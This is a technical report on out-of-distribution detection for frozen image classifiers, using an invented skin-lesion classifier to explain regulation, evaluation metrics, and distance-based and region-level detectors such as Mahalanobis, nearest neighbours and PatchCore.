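# Out-of-distribution detection for frozen image classifiers in safety-critical deployment

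## What a frozen classifier is and what a detector adds

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows none of them. In driving, robotics and medicine, a confident wrong answer can hurt people.

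Many deployed image classifiers are *frozen*, which means that nobody changes their weights (the numbers learned in training) after deployment, so they can't be retrained when a new kind of image turns up. A *post hoc detector* runs beside the trained classifier without changing its weights and gives each input a score for how little to trust the classifier's answer. Researchers disagree about what this score should measure.

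### From image to answer

The example here is an invented three-class classifier for skin lesions, small enough to work through by hand. Its training images come from a dermatoscope, a handheld skin microscope, and each shows a melanoma, an ordinary mole, or a seborrheic keratosis, which is a harmless warty growth. Real products do comparable work. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) describes software that analyzes dermoscopic or ordinary photographs of lesions suspicious for skin cancer in patients aged 18 or over. It returns a suspected diagnosis and, where applicable, a referral recommendation.

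For example, the layers of filters in ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a *feature map*, a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. The numbers in a cell mainly describe one region of the image, though they also draw on its surroundings. Pooling then averages the 49 cells into one list of 2,048 numbers, the *feature vector*. Averaging discards location and dilutes the effect of small objects. If an object alters only five of the 49 cells, those cells have a combined weight of about a tenth in the average.

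The last layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class. For each class it multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. These raw scores are the *logits*, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. With logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Suppose a clear picture of a melanoma produces logits of 4 for melanoma, 1 for mole and 0 for keratosis. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. They add up to 58.3, so melanoma gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

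Now the same network receives an image of a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that was absent from its training images. The features fit none of the three classes well, and the logits are 1, −2 and −3, each three points lower than before. The melanoma probability is still 94%, because subtracting 3 from each logit divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level.

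No set of logits can produce the answer "none of these". The three probabilities are always positive and add up to one, so at least one class gets a third or more, and the software reports the class with the highest probability. An even three-way split is the most uncertain output possible, but a blurred picture of an ordinary mole could also produce it. Real networks often give strange images a lower top probability, so some detectors use only the classifier's outputs. But in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey of add-on safety checks, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) warn that networks are likely to make confident but completely wrong predictions on images of new classes.

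### Why the weights stay fixed

The obvious fix for the carcinoma is to add it to the training set and retrain, but in medicine regulation makes this slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Later changes generally require a further submission. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) puts the approval time for some AI devices at more than a year.

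Manufacturers can avoid some of these repeat submissions by filing a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future modifications. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original marketing submission, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without filing again.

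The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency has since replaced, contains a hypothetical case very close to the skin example. A manufacturer validated lesion-analysis software with one specific camera, and its plan covers phones and tablets whose cameras meet stated minimum specifications. Adding two new smartphones that meet those specifications and pass the plan's performance tests requires no new submission, but adding a thermographic camera, which the plan does not mention, does.

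Most devices have no such plan. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, summarized in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for a different set of devices, 28 of 168 from 2024 (16.7%). According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), the European Union has no equivalent pathway yet.

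Even a permitted change takes substantial work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, diagnostic software for a scarring disease of the lungs, under its authorized plan. The retrained version had to meet the same statistical endpoints for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on data split so that no patient's images appeared in more than one partition. Its developers also had to confirm that it did no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

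Regulation aside, the people who run a classifier often cannot retrain it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually has neither the training images nor the training code. The hospital may also have access only to the software's final answer, not to its feature vectors, and this limits which detectors it can add.

### What a monitor can observe

Post hoc detectors are a kind of *runtime monitor*, a component that checks a system during operation and triggers a fallback when it finds a problem. In the skin clinic, the fallback might be to send the picture to a dermatologist without an automatic diagnosis. Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitors by whether they observe the input image, the network's internal layers, or its outputs. One simple internal monitor in their survey records, during training, the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer takes. In operation, it raises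 an alert when a value falls outside that range.

According to Schotschneider and colleagues, input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones, internal monitors often need a lot of computation, and output monitors inherit the network's tendency to be confident in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. The survey's evidence is also narrower than its subject, because ten of the sixteen methods in its main table were tested at least partly on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) or German traffic signs (GTSRB), which are quite different from clinical images.

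According to the survey, such monitors also have a legal advantage because they leave the network unchanged and so preserve its certification. This is plainly true of the weights but less clear for the product as a whole. The FDA generally requires a new submission for any modification that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and adding a detector that withholds diagnoses is arguably such a modification. A detector is still far easier to validate than a new classifier, since the diagnoses it lets through are unchanged.

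### Kinds of unfamiliar image

Three pictures will show what a detector for the skin classifier has to deal with.

The basal cell carcinoma is a case of *semantic shift*. The image shows a class the classifier was not trained on, so none of the labels it can output is correct.

A nurse's photo of a melanoma, taken with a new camera, is an example of *covariate shift*. The class is known, but the colors, sharpness or lighting differ from those in the training images. The classifier may well label the photo correctly, but it may also be wrong, and a manufacturer's list of approved cameras does not by itself stop anyone from uploading the photo.

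In the third picture, a clinician has laid a ruler beside a mole. If the training images contained no rulers, this is also covariate shift, but it affects only part of the image, and the lesion itself looks like those in the training images.

Whether all three count as OOD depends on the definition. In the broad sense, an OOD image is any image from a different distribution than the training images, and an *in-distribution* (ID) image is one from the same distribution. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used collection of benchmarks, defines OOD more narrowly for image classification, as images that share no labels with the training data. Under this definition, the carcinoma is OOD but the melanoma from the new camera is not. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which images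 the study counted as OOD.

OOD images also differ in how hard they are to detect. *Near-OOD* images closely resemble the training classes, as the carcinoma does. *Far-OOD* images plainly do not, for instance a photograph of a parking lot uploaded by mistake. In the benchmarks by Yang and colleagues, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. The label therefore depends on the training data. Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, is near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits but far-OOD for a classifier of the color photographs in CIFAR-10. Even separating ID from OOD images takes manual work. To use TinyImageNet as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, the benchmark's makers had to remove 1,207 images that showed CIFAR-10 classes.

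### Scores, thresholds and two summary numbers

A detector gives each image a single score. In this report, a higher score always means a more suspicious image, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Many detectors need two sets of ID images. The detector compares each new input with the images in the *reference set*, or with their feature vectors. Engineers hold back other ID images as a *calibration set*, which they use to choose the threshold. If they set the threshold at the 950th lowest score among 1,000 calibration images, the 50 images with higher scores would set off an alarm, a *false alarm rate* of 5%. Methods that measure distance need the two sets to be separate, because an image in both would be at distance zero from itself and its score would be misleadingly low.

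Researchers usually compare detectors by two metrics, both of which can be computed from ten invented scores. Suppose six ID images score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and four images of diseases the classifier wasn't trained on score 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

| OOD score | ID scores below it | Outcome at a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 6 | accepted |
| 0.55 | 5 of 6 | accepted |
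| 0.70 | 6 of 6 | flagged |
| 0.90 | 6 of 6 | flagged |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Four OOD and six ID images make 24 pairs. If the four OOD images score higher than 4, 5, 6 and 6 of the ID images, the OOD image has the higher score in 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

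*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting five of the six ID images would reach only 83%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.60, where the detector accepts all six. At that threshold it also accepts two of the four unfamiliar diseases, which makes FPR95 50%.

The two metrics can change by very different amounts. If the ID image at 0.60 had scored 0.80, AUROC would fall only from 0.875 to 0.833, but FPR95 would rise from 50% to 75%, because the threshold would have to move above the disease at 0.70 as well. AUROC averages over all pairs, whereas FPR95 depends on the few ID images with the highest scores. Neither metric depends on how common OOD images are in deployment, so neither gives the share of alarms that will be genuine.

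Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and the choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC, provided that the direction of the scores is reversed along with the labels. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as positive and give them the higher scores, and the definition of FPR95 above follows the ID-positive convention. Under the opposite convention, the threshold has to catch 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that raise false alarms. In the example, the threshold would drop to just under 0.35, two of the six ID images would raise false alarms, and FPR95 would be 33% instead of 50% for the same detector and scores.

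### Five views of what to measure

The simplest approach, against which researchers usually test the others, uses the classifier's own outputs, its logits or probabilities, as the warning signal. A competing approach measures the distance between the image's feature vector, taken one step earlier, and the stored vectors of training images. Pooling dilutes the features of small objects, so some researchers instead compare the feature map with reference features region by region, which produces a map of where the image deviates. Others take their features from an independent encoder, a pretrained vision network separate from the classifier. Still others argue that the score should estimate how likely the classifier's answer is to be wrong, regardless of how familiar the image looks.

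The three skin pictures show where these views differ. Training rewarded the network for separating melanomas, moles and keratoses, and nothing in it favored features that distinguish a carcinoma. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that information survives in the feature vector. For the picture with the ruler, the question is whether an unusual object beside the lesion should matter when the lesion itself is clearly visible. If the classifier correctly diagnoses the melanoma photographed with the new camera, an alarm is correct for a detector of unfamiliar images but a false alarm for a detector of errors.

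On every view, engineers need ID images, at least to set the threshold. They therefore have to ask whether those images represent the patients and cameras at the clinic where the classifier is used, whether the threshold still holds a year later, and whether a good AUROC on a public benchmark predicts anything about either.

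## Judging an input by its distance from stored training images

Distance-based detectors store the feature vectors of the training images, compute the vector of each new image, and use its distance from the stored vectors as the OOD score.

The main argument for distance is that it directly measures how similar an input is to the training images, whereas a high probability means only that one class scored higher than the others. People can also check a distance score against the stored images. When the clinic gets an alarm, for example, a dermatologist can see whether the closest training images resemble the patient's lesion.

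This method measures similarity using the network's features, which the network learned in order to separate its training classes. It works only if unfamiliar images are far from the training images in that feature space. It also requires access to the feature vectors and the training images, so in practice the manufacturer, not the hospital, would have to build the detector.

Detectors of this type differ mainly in how they represent the stored images. Some condense each class into a few statistics, and others keep a vector for every image.

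### One Gaussian per class

The best-known condensed version is the Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) gives its formulas in full.

Let φ(x) be the feature vector of image x. For each class c, the engineers average the feature vectors of its training images to get a class mean, μ_c. They then compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary around the class means and how they vary together. It is the average, over all training images, of

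(φ(x_i) − μ_c)(φ(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

where c is the class of image x_i. All classes share the same Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the OOD score is the smallest of these distances, min_c d_c(x).

The factor Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image two units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. Two units along the second feature give 2²/0.25 = 16, because training images rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

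The formula follows from assuming that the features of each class have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. The logarithm of the density at φ(x) is then a constant minus d_c(x)/2. The constant is the same for every class because Σ is shared, so the class with the smallest distance is the one in which the image would be most typical. Sharing Σ is also practical, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than can be estimated from a thousand images of one class.

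Real features may not form such clouds. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of flat and raised moles, and one feature has the value −1 for every flat mole and +1 for every raised one. The class mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so every training image gets a distance of 1. A new image with the value 0 gets a distance of 0, although no training image has a value near 0.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether real features were Gaussian within each class and rejected this for every class. With enough data, such a test also rejects features whose departures from a Gaussian would barely affect detection, so the result doesn't show that the Gaussian assumption harms detection. Still, it gave them a reason to try a score that assumes no particular shape.

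### The k-th nearest neighbor

The method of Sun and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the frozen classifier and take each one's feature vector from just before the logits.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all have length 1, and store the results.
3. Compute and normalize the feature vector of the new image in the same way.
4. Measure its Euclidean (straight-line) distance to every stored vector, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest as the OOD score.
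5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, typically one that accepts 95% of ID images.

No step requires an example of an OOD image.

In a simplified example with two features, normalized vectors lie on the unit circle, and two vectors separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The reference set has five vectors, at 0, 5, 10, 90 and 95 degrees, and k is 2. Two new images have vectors at 7 and 45 degrees.

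| Stored vector | Distance from 7° | Distance from 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 5° | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 10° | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 95° | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The second-smallest distance is about 0.05 for the image at 7 degrees and 0.68 for the image at 45 degrees, which falls in the gap between the two groups. A threshold of 0.2 would accept the first image and flag the second.

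Choosing k involves a tradeoff. With k = 1, a single stray training image at 45 degrees would give the second image a perfect score of 0. With k = 2, the same stray would only lower the score to 0.60. But a larger k can inflate the scores of images from small groups. An image at 92 degrees sits between two stored vectors and scores 0.05 with k = 2. With k = 3, its third neighbor is the vector at 10 degrees and its score jumps to 1.31, so a rare but legitimate kind of image can look more foreign than the image in the gap.

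Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 on validation data. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and 1,000 for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These values are about 1%, 40% and 100% of the training images per class, so no simple rule carries over from one dataset to another. Using the average distance to the k nearest neighbors instead of the k-th distance made little difference.

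Normalization matters much more, lowering FPR95 by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. It helps because ID images tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. Two vectors of length 10 separated by 5 degrees are 0.87 apart, while two vectors of length 1 separated by 40 degrees are 0.68 apart. Without normalization, ID images can therefore seem far from the stored training images.

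Storing a million vectors of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis statistics for the same data (a thousand class means and one covariance matrix) take about 25 megabytes, however many images there are. But a much smaller set of vectors can work about as well as the full set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 for an ordinary classifier was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. The search time also became negligible. Classifying and scoring an image took 10.3 milliseconds with the full set and 7.0 with the sample, the same as with a detector that uses only the top probability. However, a dermatologist who wanted to see the closest training images would see only those in the sample.

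The k-th distance also has a statistical interpretation as an estimate of density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within a distance r_k of the new one, the density of ID images around it is roughly

k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1))

where m is the number of features and c is a constant. A small r_k means a high density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible rule computed from this estimated density, provided that OOD images are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region where ID images are dense. A parking lot photo might fit that description. A carcinoma does not, since it will tend to appear right beside the melanomas or among them.

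### The ImageNet results of 2022

The main result was that using nearest neighbors instead of a Mahalanobis score reduced FPR95 on ImageNet by 24.8 percentage points, from 63.2% to 38.5%. Both figures come from a ResNet-50 network with supervised contrastive training, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together in feature space and can't be applied to a classifier whose weights are already fixed.

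For an ordinary ResNet-50, the more relevant case here, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 54.7% with nearest-neighbor distance and 87.4% with Mahalanobis distance. Two detectors that use the classifier's outputs did almost as well as nearest-neighbor distance on this measure. ODIN, which slightly alters the input and softens the probabilities, had 56.5%, and the energy score, which combines all the logits, had 58.4%. Both had a higher average AUROC than nearest-neighbor distance.

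The nearest-neighbor score's small lead over ODIN in FPR95 came entirely from one OOD set, Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces. On that set, the nearest-neighbor score had an FPR95 of 10.9% and ODIN 50.2%. ODIN did better on the other three sets, which show scenes, plants and animals, averaging 58.6% against 68.9% for the nearest-neighbor score. The 2022 experiments are therefore good evidence that the nearest-neighbor score improves on the original Mahalanobis score, but much weaker evidence that distance-based scores work better than output-based ones when the classifier cannot be retrained.

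### Repairing the Mahalanobis score

After normalization had helped the nearest-neighbor score so much, Müller and Hein applied it to the Mahalanobis score in 2025. Their method, *Mahalanobis++*, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance. According to Kim and Yoon, the normalized features fit the Gaussian assumption better. They tested both versions on ImageNet with three networks (a ResNet-50 and two *vision transformers*, which process an image as a set of patches). On average over five OOD sets, normalization lowered FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4% and raised AUROC from 0.802 to 0.878. The nearest-neighbor score had an FPR95 of 63.1% in the same comparison.

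Kim and Yoon also use the variance of an image's distances to all the class means. They base this on *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training, in which the features of each class cluster more tightly around their mean and the means become equally distant from one another. An ID image should then be close to one mean and far from the rest.

For instance, a melanoma might have squared distances of 4, 30 and 32 to the three class means, while a carcinoma has 4, 12 and 14. The original score is 4 for both. But the variance of the distances is about 163 for the melanoma and 19 for the carcinoma, which lies vaguely near everything. MahaVar uses this difference by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the smallest distance:

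score(x) = min_c d_c(x) − α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

On the ImageNet tests, it lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since by itself it had an AUROC of 0.599. The gain also depends on the network. Equal spacing of 1,000 class means requires at least 999 features, and one of the transformers has only 768. AUROC rose by 0.003 for that network and by 0.012 for each of the other two.

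The weight α makes the method harder to use in practice. Kim and Yoon chose it separately for each network, between 0.05 and 0.1, using OOD validation images. Raising it to 0.2 lowered ResNet-50's validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. A clinic has no sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive, so it couldn't tune α this way. A variant that uses a ratio instead of a weighted difference avoids this problem and did about as well on ResNet-50, the only network for which the main text reports it. However, Kim and Yoon have no comparable theoretical guarantee for this variant.

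### Boxes instead of clouds or neighbors

One Gaussian per class may be the wrong shape, while a store of individual vectors grows with the training set and needs a search index that someone must update when the reference images change. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that divides each class into clusters and represents each cluster as a box, defined by the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature within it.

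For a new image, the detector looks at the boxes of the predicted class, counts how many features fall outside their ranges in each box, and takes the smallest count as the score. If a box has a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for one feature and 0.1 to 0.3 for another, an image with the values 0.6 and 0.2 violates one range. A variant adds up the sizes of the violations, which gives 0.1 in this example. The detector is a graded version of the range monitor in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, which could only accept or reject an image.

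The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a class with 1,000 images gets 31 boxes. Flat moles and raised moles would no longer share a misleading mean. However, a single extreme training image can stretch a side of its box, and small clusters give unreliable limits.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the simple count had an AUROC of 0.755 for near-OOD images, against 0.711 for nearest neighbors. A version that computes the score for every class and weights it by the classifier's probability for that class reached 0.786, so about two fifths of the total gain over nearest neighbors came from reintroducing the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-100, the simple count was worse than nearest neighbors for near-OOD images (0.775 against 0.802), and the weighted version only matched them.

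### When class statistics beat neighbors

Nearest-neighbor detectors often perform worse than the alternatives on recent ImageNet tests, even though they make fewer assumptions and might be expected to perform better when there are enough images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared the detectors on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Each cell gives the AUROC for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images.

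| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.686 / 0.903 | 0.739 / 0.907 | 0.714 / 0.892 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 / 0.741 | 0.790 / 0.927 | 0.752 / 0.915 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.747 / 0.951 | 0.799 / 0.933 | 0.789 / 0.937 |

The original Mahalanobis score performs poorly on ResNet-50, where it is barely better than chance for near-OOD images, but it outperforms the nearest-neighbor score on both transformers. After normalization, the Mahalanobis score outperforms the nearest-neighbor score on all three networks.

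Most of the advantage over nearest-neighbor distance seems to come from comparing an image with a class average instead of with individual images. In an ablation by Kim and Yoon, plain Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had an average AUROC of 0.874 with normalized features, compared with 0.834 for nearest-neighbor distance. Adding the covariance matrix, which accounts for some features varying more than others, raised the average only to 0.878. Averaging many vectors removes the peculiarities of single photographs and loses little useful information if the class forms one compact group.

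Neighbors should do better where that condition fails, and some published results favor them. On CIFAR-10, Kim and Yoon found an AUROC of 0.918 for neighbors and 0.908 for Mahalanobis++. Sun and colleagues found that neighbors clearly outperformed the original Mahalanobis score on a ViT-B/16. This is the reverse of the result in the table, although only two of their OOD sets also appear in Shin and Kim's comparison. The skin classifier's engineers would have to test both methods on their own images. The case for neighbors would be strongest if one label covered several visibly different kinds of lesion.

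### Why near-OOD images remain difficult

In every cell of the table, near-OOD detection is much worse than far-OOD detection. Shin and Kim attribute this to the directions in feature space that characterize a class. A far-OOD image leaves many of the features typical of its predicted class inactive, which gives it an unusual position in feature space, whereas a near-OOD image activates them about as strongly as a real member of the class does. If the network recognizes melanomas by irregular borders and mixed colors, a carcinoma with both will be placed among the melanomas, and a better measure of overall distance won't separate them.

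Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some training images have feature values far from the center of the data. Measured one feature at a time, these values were closer on average to those of near-OOD images than to those of ID images, so storing them makes near-OOD images look more like training images. Without changing the classifier, they set a maximum distance from the mean for each feature, based on a percentile of the training data, and clip any stored value beyond it to that limit.

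Clipping lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbors on ImageNet by 5.7 percentage points for photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. Liu and colleagues call iNaturalist near-OOD, but two papers that use a later version of the same benchmark, one by Kim and Yoon and the other by Shin and Kim, class it as far-OOD. The result therefore doesn't show progress on near-OOD detection as the later papers define it.

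Shin and Kim try to find the small differences within a class that overall distance misses. Their method, PLUS, has four steps:

1. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs has 6,144 directions and uses at most 32 for any image.
2. For each class, select the 16 directions that are most active on its training images.
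3. Project the new image's feature vector onto the 16 directions of its predicted class, and compute its Mahalanobis distance there with that class's own mean and covariance.
4. Put this distance and the score of an existing detector on a common scale, then add half of the former to the latter.

Restricting the calculation to 16 directions lets each class have its own covariance matrix, because the matrix then has only 136 distinct entries, which 300 images can estimate reasonably well.

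Shin and Kim added this signal to 18 detectors on seven networks, and near-OOD AUROC improved in all 126 combinations. For Mahalanobis++, it rose from 0.747 to 0.782 on ResNet-50 and from 0.799 to 0.811 on ViT-B/16. Sixteen random directions gave no such gain, so the choice of directions matters. The autoencoder matters less, since principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, did slightly better on both transformers, though worse on ResNet-50. On far-OOD images, however, the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.933 to 0.923.

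Earlier layers of the network may also provide evidence, since two images with similar final features may have taken different paths to them. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compute the average path of each class, which is its mean feature vector at each stage of the network. They express every image as a series of deviations from the path of its predicted class. A small network, trained only on ID images, uses each deviation to predict the next, and large prediction errors count as evidence that the image is OOD. They remove the part of this evidence that the final-layer score already contains, then add the rest to that score with a fixed weight of 0.3.

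The addition lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ in 131 of 152 comparisons across 38 networks and four ID datasets, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. It takes about a third of a millisecond per image. Most of the benefit was for far-OOD images, where average FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 19.2%. For near-OOD images it fell from 42.9% to 40.8%, and about a third of the comparisons showed no improvement. De la Jara and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the network often confidently assigns a near-OOD image to a known class, and the image then follows that class's usual path.

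Yahiaoui and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added earlier layers to their boxes. On CIFAR-100, adding three convolutional layers per network block to the final features raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers respond to edges, colors and textures, which differ little between two kinds of skin lesion photographed through the same dermatoscope.

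Even with Mahalanobis++ and PLUS together, FPR95 for near-OOD images was still 67% on ResNet-50, 64% on ViT-B/16 and 65% on Swin-T. If a detector for the skin classifier did no better on basal cell carcinomas, it would accept about two out of three as familiar, and the software would report each one as a melanoma, a mole or a keratosis.

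## Mapping which regions of an image deviate from the training images

A region-level deviation map measures how far each cell of the feature map is from the training images, before pooling can dilute the signal from a small foreign object.

Suppose the ruler beside the mole raises one feature by 2 in five of the 49 cells. Pooling reduces this increase to 5 × 2/49, or about 0.2. If the feature typically varies by 0.5 between cells and by 0.3 between images after pooling, each ruler cell deviates by four times the usual amount, but the pooled feature deviates by less than usual.

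A map also shows a reviewer which part of an image is unusual, while a single high score indicates only that something is. If the map is bright over a ruler and dark over the lesion, a dermatologist can remove the ruler and retake the picture. If it is bright over the lesion, she has a reason to look for a disease that was missing from the training images. This benefit is plausible, but the usual experiments measure how well a map agrees with hand-marked pixels, not whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

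### What pooling discards

Two methods from one group at the University of Southern California measure how much detection improves when a detector uses more than the average. Both work with frozen classifiers and score whole images, without mapping which regions deviate.

Before pooling, each feature is a grid of values called a channel, and pooling keeps only its mean. A channel with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a channel with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 both have a mean of 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73, and their maximums are 1 and 4. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the information that pooling discards. One version replaces each channel's mean μ with μ + γσ, where σ is the standard deviation and γ is a constant. The other replaces the mean with the maximum. An existing detector then uses the new vector instead of the vector of means.

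The table gives the FPR95 of nearest-neighbor distance on ImageNet with Swin-B, a vision transformer.

| OOD images | Mean only | Mean plus spread | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 68.0% | 16.0% | 61.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 82.4% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| Places (scenes) | 81.0% | 66.2% | 87.9% |
| Textures | 54.5% | 17.7% | 36.5% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 59.8% | 26.7% | 62.2% |
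| Average | 69.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

Adding the spread nearly halved the average. Adding the maximum hardly changed it and made detection worse on three of the five sets, even though the maximum should respond most strongly to a small object. The improvement therefore can't come simply from recovering peaks that pooling had flattened.

The 25% reduction that Hassan and colleagues report for Swin-B is relative to GEN, an output-based score with an FPR95 of 49.6%, so FPR95 fell by about 12 percentage points. On near-OOD images, the relative reduction was 25.5% for Swin-B but only 2.6% for ResNet-50.

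In the companion paper *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) use the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each channel to adjust an existing score. They cap the chosen statistic at a fixed limit in every channel, add up the capped values, and multiply the energy score by the total. The energy score is defined so that familiar images score higher, so the method works when familiar images also produce larger totals.

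For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score alone had an average FPR95 of 35.5%. Multiplying the score by the sum of the channel means lowered this to 24.9%, while using standard deviations or maximums instead lowered it to 17.7% and 16.6%, respectively. The channel means are the pooled feature vector, so more than half of the largest reduction required no information that pooling had discarded. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, none of the reduction required discarded information, because the means lowered FPR95 the most, from 57.5% to 28.4%. The other two statistics lowered it to 29.8% and 29.9%.

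Pooling thus discards useful information in some networks, though the loss seems small in others. However, the images in these tests are foreign as a whole, such as close-ups of surfaces given to an object classifier. They are a poor substitute for images with a single foreign region, such as an ordinary mole with a ruler beside it. A channel's maximum or spread also doesn't show a reviewer where in the image the deviation is.

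### Building the map

The best-known way to build a map is PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find defects in manufactured products. A *patch* here means a region of the image that the network represents by one feature vector. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Run the ID training images through a fixed network and take the feature map of each from a layer before pooling. A transformer that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 produces a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 vectors.
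2. Store these vectors as references. Ten thousand images produce 1.96 million of them.
3. Thin the store to a representative subset, called a *coreset*.
4. Run the new image through the same layer and measure the distance from each of its 196 vectors to the nearest stored one.
5. Put the 196 distances back in their places on the 14 by 14 grid.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and smooth it.

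Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCon*, write the score of a patch with feature vector z as

s(z) = min ‖z − m‖, taken over all vectors m in the memory M

where M is the thinned store. This is the nearest-neighbor distance used for whole images, with k = 1, applied 196 times.

The third step is usually greedy. It starts with one vector and repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already kept. Suppose the values are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and only two can be kept. Starting from 0, the greedy rule adds 10, which leaves every discarded value within 2 of a kept one. A random pair would omit the 10 half the time, and a normal patch with that value would then look abnormal. But if the 10 came from a speck of dirt in one training image, the greedy rule would still keep it, and a similar speck in a new image would look normal.

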